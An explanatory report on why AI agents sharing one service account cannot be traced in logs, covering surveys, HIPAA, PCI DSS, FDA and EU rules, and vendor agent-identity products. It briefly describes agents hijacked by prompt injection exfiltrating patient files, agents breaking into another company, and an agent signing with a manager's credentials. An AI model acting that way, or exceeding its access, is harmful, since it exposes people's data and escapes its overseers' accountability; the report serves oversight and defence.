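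This is a smaller problem than unrelated agents sharing a credential, because the company at least knows which parent to switch off. It still needs to know which helper went wrong to find the cause. A column in SC Media, a security trade publication, notes that traditional investigations assume the account or server is still there to examine. A temporary agent can finish its task and disappear before anyone suspects a problem, so investigators have only whatever the company saved while the agent was running.

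### Other consequences of sharing

Besides removing the agent from the log, a shared service account makes privilege compromise (T3) more likely. The account must hold every permission that any of the twelve agents needs, and each agent can use all of them, which is how the reporting agent could edit supplier records.

Some combinations of permissions are more dangerous than the same permissions held separately. If the company adds an agent that releases payments, `svc-purchasing` can then change a supplier's bank details and send money to the new account. A thief who hijacks any one agent with suitable tools can do both, whereas with separate accounts, a thief who hijacked the supplier agent could change the details but would still have to wait for a payment.

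The permissions are also hard to revoke. When the company retires an agent, someone has to work out whether the other eleven rely on the permissions that agent used. Normally they could check the log, but with a shared account it doesn't show which agent used which permission. Google Cloud advises creating a separate account for each application for similar reasons. When applications share an account, their needs diverge over time, so the account accumulates access, and when one application is shut down, it may be unclear whether anything still needs the account.

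A shared account also makes identity spoofing (T9) easier. Google's access tokens are bearer tokens, so an application that receives one from another can use it in the same way. If the invoice agent leaks a token for `svc-purchasing`, whoever picks it up can pass for the supplier agent, the payments agent or any other agent on the account. An attacker can therefore impersonate a well-protected agent by getting a token from the least protected one.

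In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said their organisation would stop a misbehaving agent by disabling the identity it uses, and the same share said it would revoke active session tokens. On a shared account, disabling the identity stops all twelve agents, and 40 employees lose them in the middle of the working day.

Another 42% said they would shut down the computing environment where the agent runs. That can stop a single agent if each has its own environment, but a thief who has stolen the secret can keep using it from elsewhere. Replacing the secret would lock the thief out, but someone then has to update all twelve agents at about the same time, or some will fail. This may be one reason organisations leave shared secrets in place. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never did.

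### Whether sharing is really the cause

An action can become untraceable even when no account is shared, most simply because a log is missing. One network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. According to Atwell's report, tracking it down "took forever" because the company had barely any audit trails for non-human accounts. Nothing in the story suggests that agents shared the credential.

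Evidence can also be complete but split between organizations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 intrusion in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic as the company responsible. The link emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected. Giving each agent a separate account inside OpenAI would not by itself have let Hugging Face work out which company to contact.

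Sharing a service account doesn't always make an action untraceable. Google Cloud lets a program with its own identity create a short-lived credential for a service account, and most Google services then log both the service account and the identity that created the credential. If each of the twelve agents uses its own identity to borrow `svc-purchasing` this way, the log still identifies the agent. But if one central program creates the credentials for all twelve, the log shows that program every time instead of the agent.

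Actions can't be traced to an individual agent when the target system can't tell its callers apart, and a shared account is only the most common cause. An auditor therefore learns more by asking whether the target system receives anything it can verify that differs between agents than by asking whether any agents share an account.

Where it receives nothing of the kind, the agent software's own records may still restore the link. Many companies run their agents through an orchestrator, a program that starts the agents and passes their calls to tools. Suppose the orchestrator in the example logged each call:

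`14:02:11 run=8812 agent=supplier-updates user=maria update_supplier(4471)`

An investigator can match the entry in the second log to the database's entry because the time, operation and supplier agree. This narrows the 480 pairs to one, and the company has its answer within minutes. The action is still traceable despite the shared account, but tracing it depends on the second log.

That answer is reliable only if the orchestrator logged every call, including calls that seemed to fail, with the right agent and employee, and nobody has altered its log since. The credential must also have been unusable outside the orchestrator, because a developer with a copy of the secret could have changed supplier 4471 directly and left no orchestrator entry. The database's log cannot confirm any of these conditions.

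The company can partly test the last condition by comparing the two logs. If the database shows 311 updates by `svc-purchasing` on 6 October and the orchestrator shows 310, someone may have used the account by another route, or the orchestrator may have missed a call. Matching the entries one by one is more reliable than comparing totals, because a missing call and an extra one would cancel out.

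The orchestrator's log is weaker evidence in a dispute with an outsider than in an internal investigation. If the company only wants to know which agent to fix, nobody has much reason to falsify the log, and it is probably good enough. But if the supplier is never paid and sues, the company might argue that Maria acted outside her authority or that a contractor's agent malfunctioned, and its main evidence would be a log that it wrote and could have edited. *Five Primitives* makes this objection to conventional logging in general, because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record.

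The same doubt can arise inside the company. The team that runs the orchestrator may be under suspicion, because one of its engineers could have used the secret. If other people administer the database's log, it would be better evidence than the orchestrator's log, but it shows only `svc-purchasing`. Because that account is shared, only the orchestrator's log identifies the agent, and the suspected team controls that log.

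### How common sharing is

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on how often companies share credentials among agents and whether they can trace what the agents do. Companies that sell identity or credential products paid for all three. Strata and Aembit each funded a survey run by the Cloud Security Alliance and helped write its questions, as Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and Baron disclose. 1Password conducted its own, with a questionnaire prepared by KW Research.

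| Survey | Respondents and date | Shared credentials | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | 35% rely on shared service accounts for agents | 28% can reliably trace agent actions to a human or system in all environments, 46% in some and 9% in none; 16% are unsure |
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 43% use a shared or generic service account; 31% let agents work under a human user's identity | 32% can very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's; 69% agree that they can trace an agent's actions to the context or initiator |
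| Atwell, for 1Password | 1,000 full-time US employees at firms with at least 250 staff, 26 May to 3 June 2026 | No published question on shared service accounts | 71% report gaps in seeing which agents use credentials; 35% report difficulty tracking or auditing the use of non-human credentials |

The figures of 35% and 43% do not show that sharing is growing, because the two surveys asked different questions. The Strata survey asked how organisations authenticate agents. According to its press release, the figures for API keys and passwords cover methods that respondents "use or plan to use". The 35% appears beside those figures in a Strata article, so it probably includes plans too, although the article presents all three as current use. Aembit's survey asked how the organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent acts. Respondents could choose several answers, and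 36% chose a dedicated identity for the agent, so an organisation with one shared account and fifty separate ones could be among the 43%.

Another of Baron's questions was about what typically determines an agent's access. Only 11% of respondents chose a shared or generic account, while 25% chose predefined rules and 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request. The 11% does not contradict the 43%, because this question concerns permissions and seems to have allowed only one answer. But it suggests that many organisations that share accounts do not regard sharing as their main arrangement.

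The Strata survey found that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions everywhere the agents run. Strata's article describes this as tracing actions back to a "human sponsor", but the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the wording "a human or system", which is a much easier standard to meet. Maria's company could trace every change to `svc-purchasing`, call that a system, and truthfully count itself among the 28%. The share of organisations that can find the person behind every action may well be lower.

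Many respondents may also have had little experience with agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the page that introduces the full Strata report, 40% of organisations had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests, and 19% planned to deploy agents within a year. Some answers on tracing may therefore describe a pilot, or what respondents expected to be able to do later.

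The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) bases its title on Aembit's survey, in which 68% of respondents did not say they could distinguish the two "very clearly". That 68% would include anyone who could do so fairly clearly, but the title drops the "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, which would have supported a much more positive headline, though only 25% agreed strongly. The two results are compatible, because a company might be able to trace an action after some work and still not see at a glance whether an agent took it.

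The 68% is also little evidence about agents that share a service account with one another. If only agents use `svc-purchasing`, the company can tell that an agent changed supplier 4471, but not which of the twelve did it. The survey question fits borrowed employee accounts better, since those mix people's actions with agents'. Baron presents the 68% as a result of shared and human identities, which is plausible, but the report does not compare organisations that share accounts with those that do not.

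1Password's question about which agents are using credentials comes closest to the problem in the example. Of all respondents, 71% reported gaps in visibility, as did half of those who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure". But only 35% of the same sample chose "difficulty tracking or auditing how credentials are used" from a list of problems their company had experienced with non-human identities. The results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. A gap in visibility is easier to report than a difficulty someone has actually run into, and the second question covers all non-human identities rather than agents alone.

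The sponsors benefit from alarming results. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* notes that 1Password is building a credential broker, a service that would tie each credential it issues to a particular agent and the person who authorised it. The sponsors disclosed their role, and their interest does not make the answers false, but it could affect which questions they asked and which results reached the headlines.

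The 43% is uncertain mainly because the people who answered an online survey may not represent companies in general, and may not know how their agents log in. In Baron's survey, 12% said they were unsure how their organisation represented its agents' identities, and others may have guessed. Sample size matters less, though even a random sample of 228 would leave a margin of about six percentage points either side.

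The surveys are reasonable evidence that sharing is a familiar practice and that many security staff doubt they can trace agents. They cannot show what fraction of agents share an account or how many actions are untraceable, because nobody checked the logs. A company could test its own ability to trace actions with little effort. It could pick a hundred recent changes at random from a target system's log, ask its investigators to identify the agent and the employee behind each, and count how many they got right. The sample would need to include some changes whose origin the company already knew, because otherwise it could not tell a confident wrong answer from a correct one.

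## Why actions nobody can attribute hold up regulated deployments

If Maria's company can't tell which agent changed supplier 4471, it has to chase a payment and find the fault. A hospital or drug manufacturer with the same problem may also have to answer to a regulator. For a few specific actions, regulated organisations cannot deploy agents until they can attribute those actions. For most others, this requirement is an inference, because the people who wrote the rules were thinking mainly of human users, and the wording often leaves it unclear whether an agent counts as a user.

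"Blocked" can also mean several things. A law may forbid what the agent does. An auditor may find that the arrangement fails a standard, and the organisation then has to fix or justify it. Or the organisation's own compliance staff may refuse to approve the agent, even though no rule forbids it, because they could not answer questions about it later.

The rules call for a unique identifier for whoever acts, a record of the action, a named person who answers for it, or all three. Shared accounts mainly make it harder to provide the identifier and the record, while naming a responsible person is comparatively easy.

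### Rules that require a unique identifier

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the wording of the rule's *Technical safeguards* section as of July 2026.

PCI DSS is a security standard that the card industry expects companies handling payment card data to follow, though it is not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* gives the official position on shared logins, and Cloudaware's *If accounts used by systems or applications can be used for interactive* reproduces the conditions for accounts that belong to software.

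Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations covers electronic records that the FDA requires, for example from drug manufacturers. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* has the text as of August 2026.

| Rule | Operative words | Agents on a shared account |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(i) | "Assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity" | Break the rule if an agent is a "user", which is unclear |
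| PCI DSS 8.2.2 | Companies must prevent shared credentials "unless needed for an exceptional circumstance" | Need a documented exception if the assessor counts agents as users |
| PCI DSS 8.6.1 | "Every action taken is attributable to an individual user" | Probably fall outside the rule if no person can log in to the account |
| FDA, 21 CFR 11.100(a) | "Each electronic signature shall be unique to one individual" | Break the rule if an agent signs with a person's signature |
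| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(d) | "Limiting system access to authorized individuals" | Unclear, because an agent is not an individual |

### Health data: is an agent a "user"?

HIPAA marks unique user identification as "Required", while other items, such as automatic logoff, are only "Addressable". If an addressable measure would not be reasonable, eCFR's *Security and Privacy* lets the organisation document why and use an equivalent alternative where one is reasonable. Required measures have no such exception. A hospital where three nurses share a login therefore almost certainly breaks the rule, even if it documents its reasons.

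It is less clear whether twelve agents on one account break the rule too. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", and "entity" could include software. Another clause requires hospitals to verify that a "person or entity seeking access" is the one claimed, and it would leave a large gap if it didn't cover programs. But the access control clause refers to "persons or software programs", so the drafters evidently had a phrase for software and didn't use it when they defined a user.

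The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers the rule, has proposed wording that would mostly settle the question. The Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require organisations to give a unique identifier to each "technology asset" as well as to each user, so that they can track activity whether it comes from a person, hardware, a software program or a device. The notice describes the change as both an added requirement and a clarification, so it doesn't prove that software falls outside the present rule.

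HHS has not adopted the proposal. According to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), an article from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has moved its projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule under "long term actions".

Even the proposed wording would leave room for argument. If twelve agents run the same program with different instructions, a hospital could count that program as one technology asset with one identifier. This would defeat HHS's stated purpose of telling apart the activities of all users and assets, but the hospital's lawyers could still argue for it because the requirement does not use the word "agent".

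The proposal would also require each employee to use separate identities for ordinary and administrative work, so that an intruder who gets into one does not automatically get into the other. A shared service account combines its users' access under one identity, so an intruder who gets into it gets all of that access.

### Payment cards: is the login interactive?

PCI DSS is clearer about its purpose. WithPCI's *All users are assigned a unique ID before access to system components*, which reproduces the standard, says requirement 8.2.1 is meant to make all users' actions "attributable to an individual". The PCI Security Standards Council says the limits on shared credentials apply to everyone, not only administrators. PCI DSS does allow exceptions, which HIPAA's identifier rule does not.

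Requirement 8.6.1 covers accounts that belong to software, but only if they allow interactive login, meaning that a person can log in with them directly. According to Cloudaware's reproduction of the conditions, the company must prevent interactive use except in exceptional circumstances and limit how long it lasts. It must document the business reason and get management's approval. It must also confirm the person's identity before granting access and be able to attribute every action to an individual user. WithPCI notes that these conditions were best practice until 31 March 2025 and mandatory after that.

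The conditions in 8.6.1 suit an engineer who logs in as `svc-purchasing` to repair something. An agent that uses the account constantly could hardly qualify as an exceptional circumstance, but it may not need to. If the account accepts requests only from programs, no interactive login takes place and 8.6.1 does not apply. Schellman, a firm that assesses companies against the standard, reads the neighbouring requirement 8.6.2, on passwords written into code, as likewise covering only interactive logins.

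A company could therefore put twelve agents on one account and meet 8.6.1 by preventing people from logging in to it. But an assessor who regarded each agent as a user would object under 8.2.2. Competent assessors could disagree about this, and the company might not learn its own assessor's view until the assessment.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an even harder case. They may type a password into a login page and click through menus as an employee would. The login looks interactive, but no individual is present for the company to identify.

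The PCI Security Standards Council has begun to address agents in *AI Principles*, which offers high-level advice for AI in payment environments and describes agentic systems as able to "perform actions on their own behalf". That description is hard to reconcile with a standard that calls for every action to be traceable to an individual.

### Medicines: who may sign?

The FDA's rule on signatures comes closest to an outright prohibition. Suppose an agent at a drug manufacturer corrects a temperature reading in a production batch record, then signs the record as reviewed using a quality manager's credentials. Under eCFR's text of Part 11, only the genuine owner may use an electronic signature of this kind. The agent's signature breaks that rule even if the manager agreed to it and the log shows exactly what happened.

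A separate account for the agent would not solve this. The FDA's Part 11 defines an electronic signature as something an individual adopts or authorises as the binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. An agent therefore can't have one, even though it can sign data with a cryptographic key. Part 11 bars the agent only from signing, so the manufacturer can still use it to prepare the record, as long as the quality manager reviews and signs it.

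Part 11 is less clear about changes that need no signature. It requires manufacturers to limit access to authorised individuals and to check that only they can alter a record. The FDA can hardly have meant this literally, because it would then exclude all software, even a laboratory instrument that sends its readings to a database. A more plausible reading is that an authorised person must be responsible for whatever the software does. If so, a shared account that does not show who started the agent run is a poor way to demonstrate compliance, though the text never mentions such an account.

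Part 11 is also unusual in using the older language of repudiation. It requires controls to ensure that a signer "cannot readily repudiate the signed record as not genuine". The controls must make denial difficult, but not impossible, and they concern people who sign. The requirement does not obviously apply to an agent's unsigned edit, although the manufacturer may need the evidence just as much in that case.

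### Rules that require a record

A log full of `svc-purchasing` entries may satisfy a rule that requires only a record. HIPAA requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data. A shared account's log records activity, but reviewers may not be able to examine it usefully. The eCFR text also requires hospitals to review their audit logs and access reports regularly. A reviewer may see that one account opened thousands of patient files, but without knowing which agent opened which file, they can't judge whether each agent had a reason to.

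The HHS notice in the Federal Register explains why computers should log users off automatically. If an intruder uses a session that someone left open, the activity appears to come from an authorised user, which makes it hard for the hospital to investigate. A hospital creates the same problem when it deliberately sets up an agent to work under a nurse's login, because the agent's actions appear to be the nurse's.

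Part 11 requires an audit trail with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. The clause doesn't define "operator" or expressly require the operator's name, but it does require that changes leave the earlier information visible. The log entry for supplier 4471 contained neither the old bank details nor the new ones, so an inspector at a drug factory could object to an entry like this without knowing which agent was responsible.

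WithPCI's *Audit logs capture all actions taken by any individual with administrative access* describes a PCI DSS requirement that covers people with administrative rights, including those who log in to an application's account. An agent with the same rights can do as much damage, but it is not clear whether it counts as an individual.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates the AI system itself. Article 12, as Bengio and colleagues quote it, says that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, in order to identify risks, support monitoring after the system is on the market and allow operational oversight. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters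 Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that edits supplier records may well fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions, but the words they quote from Article 12 support only the requirement that logs be automatic. They also present Article 13, on transparency, as a basis for giving agents identities, but the passages they cite are about understanding a system's characteristics and output. A company could automatically log everything its agents did under one account name and reasonably argue that it met the quoted words of both articles. That argument would be weaker if the log were too vague to support the oversight that Article 12 is meant to enable.

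Other rules show that lawmakers can require software to be identified directly. EU transaction-reporting rules require investment firms to identify the algorithm behind an investment decision, and using one label for a dozen algorithms would defeat the purpose. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use, also covers more than individuals. AU-10 includes processes in its wording, and IA-9 deals with uniquely identifying services and applications. The catalogue does not ban shared accounts, though. AC-2 requires organisations to decide which types of account they allow, and IA-4 lets an identifier belong to a group or role as well as to a person or service.

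### What authorities have said about agents

The most direct official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which published guidance on agents in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises developers to give each agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. It also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key not on it. It lists the theft of keys shared across several agents as one way attackers impersonate them.

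The guidance treats accountability as a risk in its own right. In one example, several agents together approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent planned the work, another retrieved information and a third carried it out, and each has its own fragment of the log. The company struggles to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or "demonstrate compliance". Separate accounts would help with the fragmented log, but someone would still have to work out which agent's contribution caused the error.

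The six agencies also say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Handling patient records or card payments is hard to describe that way, so a hospital or payment company that followed this advice would keep agents away from much of its core work. However, this is guidance with no legal force of its own.

The advice is only partly about attribution, since accountability is one of five groups of risk in the guidance, alongside excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour and failures that spread between connected agents. The agencies want caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. A hospital with perfect records of which agent did what would have dealt with only one of the five groups, so the advice would still apply to it.

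Bengio and colleagues describe similar positions in Singapore and China. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants identity management to cover agents, to track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. In China, a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration calls for a central platform where people could look up who developed an agent, how it is deployed and what it can do. A Chinese standards committee is also working on identity codes for agents and on how to issue their credentials.

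In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has come closest to saying that missing identities hold up deployment. It states that the benefits of broad adoption "cannot be realized without" an understanding of how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents. This is a judgement about what adoption needs, not a requirement that organisations must meet before deploying an agent.

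### When it is enough for the organisation to answer

There is a good case that regulators needn't care which agent acted, because a hospital that chooses to deploy agents should answer for what they do. If one of them sends a patient's file to a stranger, the patient has no reason to care whether it was the scheduling agent or the billing agent. If the hospital couldn't tell which of its twelve agents sent the file, that would be a second failure on its part.

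The rules partly work this way already. HIPAA places its duties on the organisation and requires it to name a security official responsible for its policies and procedures. A hospital can do that before it has any agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk. This works well for paying compensation or deciding whom a regulator should summon, and it avoids a long argument about which piece of software was at fault.

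A shared service account works badly for duties that depend on what one particular agent did, such as breach notification under HIPAA. In a hypothetical hospital, twelve agents share an account and open 9,000 patients' files over a weekend. A prompt injection hijacks one agent, which sends 300 of those files to an outsider. The other agents opened the remaining 8,700 for legitimate reasons.

The eCFR text requires the hospital to notify each patient whose data it knows or reasonably believes the breach exposed. If the log records each agent's actions separately, the hospital can start from the hijacked agent's entries and send about 300 letters. Because the breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital can report it to HHS after the end of the year, along with its other small breaches.

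If the log shows only the shared account, the hospital knows that some files went where they should not have, but may not know whose. HIPAA presumes that a disclosure it does not permit is a breach unless the hospital demonstrates a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor in judging that probability is whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. The hospital also bears the burden of proving that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. The cautious course is to write to all 9,000 patients. The hospital would then have to notify HHS at the same time as the patients, as well as prominent media outlets if more than 500 of those affected live in one state.

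That a hospital must notify everyone when its log is ambiguous is an inference from the presumption and the burden of proof, not something the regulation states. The hospital might be able to narrow the number of people to notify with other evidence, such as a network log of the files that left the building. It must send the notices without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovered the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The 60 days include any time spent matching one log against another.

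If an outside vendor runs the agents for the hospital, it must tell the hospital, as far as possible, which patients the breach affected. If all its agents shared one account, the vendor might only be able to send a very long list of patients who may have been affected.

Attribution can also help an organisation defend itself. Under HIPAA, it is not a breach when a member of a hospital's staff, or someone else acting under its authority, opens a record unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, provided that no improper use or disclosure follows. Suppose an agent opens the wrong patient's file while carrying out a nurse's request. The exception was written for people, but the hospital could argue that it applies because the nurse's request was honest. To make that argument, the hospital needs to know which nurse made the request and what she asked for, and a log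 that contains only the service account doesn't show either.

### How "blocked" works in practice

Regulators often learn of attribution failures after harm has occurred. The Federal Register notice lists four cases from HHS's investigations as examples of weak technical controls. In one, an employee sold the data of more than 12,000 people, and HHS suspected that the organisation had failed to record and examine activity in its systems. None of the four cases involves an AI agent. They show that poor logging can become part of a case against an organisation, but not that HHS would have stopped the organisation from deploying the system.

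A PCI DSS assessment can catch a problem earlier. For requirement 8.6.1, as WithPCI reproduces it, the assessor examines the application accounts that allow interactive use and interviews the administrators. If the result is bad, the company can still keep the deployment by giving the agents separate accounts or disabling interactive login. It can also document an exception, although that would be hard to defend for an agent in daily use.

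Missing attribution probably stops deployments most often through a firm's own decision not to deploy, though this is also an inference. Bengio and colleagues report that uncertainty over agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption, but they don't single out attribution, and a firm that turns down an agent has little reason to publish why.

The inference is still plausible because of the risk a compliance officer accepts by approving the agent. *SARC* observes that in regulated settings, organisations often check obligations only after the agent has acted. The officer then relies on the log, and if it names a shared account, they accept in advance that some questions about who acted will have no answer. That may be a reasonable risk for an agent that summarises public documents. For one that can open every patient's file, the officer could refuse approval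 even without being able to cite a rule the agent would break.

Better records would remove that reason for refusing, but they would not make the deployment lawful. *SARC* proposes building regulatory obligations into the agent's software as checks, and it states that it is not a legal compliance certification. An auditor could confirm that the software applied every check the company wrote, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the company had understood the regulation correctly when it wrote them.

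## Giving each agent its own identity

The most direct repair for Maria's company is to stop sharing `svc-purchasing` and give each of its twelve agents an account of its own. The supplier database would then log the change like this:

`2026-10-06 14:02:11 agent-supplier-updates UPDATE supplier/4471 OK`

The 480 possible pairs of agent and employee fall to 40, because the entry names one agent but still none of the 40 employees.

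A list of runs also becomes much more useful. In the example, eight runs are open at any moment, or two-thirds of a run per agent if the work is spread evenly. If runs start at random times, there is about a 51% chance (e^(−2/3)) that no other run of the supplier agent was open at 14:02, so the list alone would be enough to identify the run. A busy agent's runs are harder to identify this way. If the supplier agent handled half of all runs, an average of four of its other runs would be open.

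### Definition, version or run

Giving an agent its own identity could mean assigning one to the agent's definition, which is the instructions, model and tools that a team maintains under one name. It could also mean assigning a new identity to every version the company deploys, or to every run.

| What gets its own identity | What the log entry lets an investigator establish | Identities needed in the example |
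|---|---|---|
| The definition | Which agent acted, and so which team to call | 12 in total |
| Each deployed version | Also which instructions, model and tools it was using | 288 a year, if each agent gets two updates a month |
| Each run | Also which task the change belonged to, and what else the agent did during it | 960 in an eight-hour day |

Suppose the purchasing team rewrote the supplier agent's instructions on 5 October, the day before the change. If only the definition has an identity, an investigator needs the deployment history to find out whether the new instructions were in use at 14:02. That is usually easy, but not if the team was rolling out the new version gradually and both versions were running at once.

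Investigators can answer the most questions when each run has its own identity, but 960 new accounts a day would be impractical if someone had to set up permissions for each. A simpler arrangement is to keep one account per agent and have the issuer add the version and run number to the credential as signed fields. The permissions stay with the account, and adding the run number takes almost no extra work. The target system has to log those fields, though, and an older database may log only the account name.

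Nobody has settled which level should be standard. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for views on this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) would make the level depend on the agent. Under this scheme, a long-lived agent keeps one identity across restarts, while a short-lived one gets a new identity each time it runs. A copied agent also gets its own identity, linked to the original's, because the two will diverge as they accumulate different histories.

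### How a platform issues an identity

How reliably a separate account identifies an agent depends on how the agent proves that the account is its own. If the company creates twelve accounts and stores their passwords in configuration files, a team in a hurry can copy one of the passwords for a new agent, so that two agents again share an account.

Workload identity avoids the password. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a program in a container (a sealed package that holds the program and everything it needs). The platform that runs the workload vouches for it. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials, is a common basis for this. In Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, which describes a service built on SPIFFE, the process runs roughly as follows:

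1. An engineer deploys the supplier agent. The platform assigns it a name that begins with `spiffe://`, followed by the organisation's domain and the path to the resource that hosts the agent.
2. The platform establishes where the software is running. A cloud platform started the container itself, so it has no need to ask the agent for a password. On a company's own servers, a program such as SPIRE, an open-source implementation of SPIFFE, can ask the operating system which process wants an identity and compare the answer with a list that an administrator has approved.
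3. The platform issues a certificate, a signed file that ties the agent's name to a public key. The workload holds the matching private key. Google's certificates are valid for 24 hours, and the platform renews them automatically.
4. When the agent needs to use a Google Cloud service, it requests an access token tied to that certificate.
5. The service checks the credentials, checks that this agent may do what it is asking to do, and logs the agent's name.

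Copying an agent's configuration no longer copies its identity. If the invoice team deploys an exact copy of the supplier agent's files, the platform treats the copy as a different workload and gives it a different name. A stored key for `svc-purchasing`, by contrast, works from any machine.

The check shows that a request came from a particular workload, but not that the agent inside was behaving properly, so an agent that has followed a prompt injection still gets valid credentials. The platform also can't distinguish between agents inside a workload. If the company runs all twelve agents in one program in one container, the platform may issue a single identity for all of them. The database would then log all twelve under one shared account again, although that account would have a better credential.

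### What the current products record

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer identities for agents. Their documentation shows what customers can set up, though not how many have done so.

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a company creates agent identities from a blueprint, which is a template for an agent. Microsoft describes an agent identity as a specific running instance, and several can share one blueprint. In an audit entry, `agentType` distinguishes agents from ordinary applications and people, and `blueprintId` identifies the template. An investigator can therefore see which instance acted and which blueprint it came from. However, the same instance can presumably handle many tasks, so identifying the instance does not identify a particular run.

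These logs cover sign-ins and changes to the identities themselves. They would not record what happened to supplier 4471, which still has to be recorded in the supplier database. Searching them also takes some care, because agents' sign-ins may appear in any of four sign-in logs, and an investigator who fetches audit entries through Microsoft's programming interface has to add a special header to see some agent types.

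Google ties an agent's identity to the deployed resource, so an identical replacement for a deleted agent gets a new identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* also explains how to create an identity first and add or update the code later. Because the same code can run under two identities and one identity can cover different code, tracing an action to specific code also requires the deployment history. If the customer has turned on logging, the log for a Google Cloud resource shows the agent, and also the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf.

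Amazon Web Services (AWS) creates a "workload identity" when a customer deploys an agent through its AgentCore service. Customers can create one by hand for agents that run elsewhere, according to AWS's *Understanding agent identities*. The final log may still not show who was behind a request. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list the company's storage folders. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the request under a role like `agentcore-bot` and not under the employee. Ellin's company, Teleport, sells a product for this problem. If several agents reached AWS through that same role, the log entry might not distinguish them either, even if each had its own workload identity.

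Huang and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme in which agents have decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a single central issuer. An agent would use a private key to prove that it controls its identifier. Other parties would attach signed statements, called verifiable credentials, about, for example, who built the agent and what it may do. A sub-agent would carry a verifiable link to its parent.

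| System | What the audit log shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The agent identity, its type and its blueprint, for sign-ins and changes to identities | On offer, with some monitoring features in preview |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | The agent, plus the user when it acts for one, for access to Google Cloud resources | On offer, though some setup code uses a beta interface |
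| AWS AgentCore Identity | Who made a request, which may be a role and not an individual agent | On offer |
| Decentralised identifiers (Huang and colleagues) | The design calls for actions traceable to a specific instance | Proposed |

Huang and colleagues argue that adapting existing identity protocols is not enough for systems of many agents. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that existing standards do work well when an agent stays within one organisation and the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work very independently. That makes decentralised identifiers hard to justify for Maria's company, which owns both the agents and the database and can choose an issuer that both trust. They make more sense when one company's agent has to prove its identity to another company's agent and the two have no issuer in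 common.

The same white paper warns that if vendors each develop their own agent identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection to each one, and companies will have to understand several security models. There is some movement toward identity systems that work across vendors. According to *Service Dependencies* (2026), a page on an independent site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, agents on outside platforms such as AWS Bedrock can authenticate through Entra.

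### NIST's work so far

Companies that want an official standard will have to wait. In October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), based partly on more than 600 responses to the NCCoE's concept paper. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

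NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans to demonstrate working systems in its laboratory, then publish a practice guide with example designs. In mid-November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still marked "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) Buyers can reasonably use the tenets as a checklist, but vendors can't yet claim to have passed a NIST test of them.

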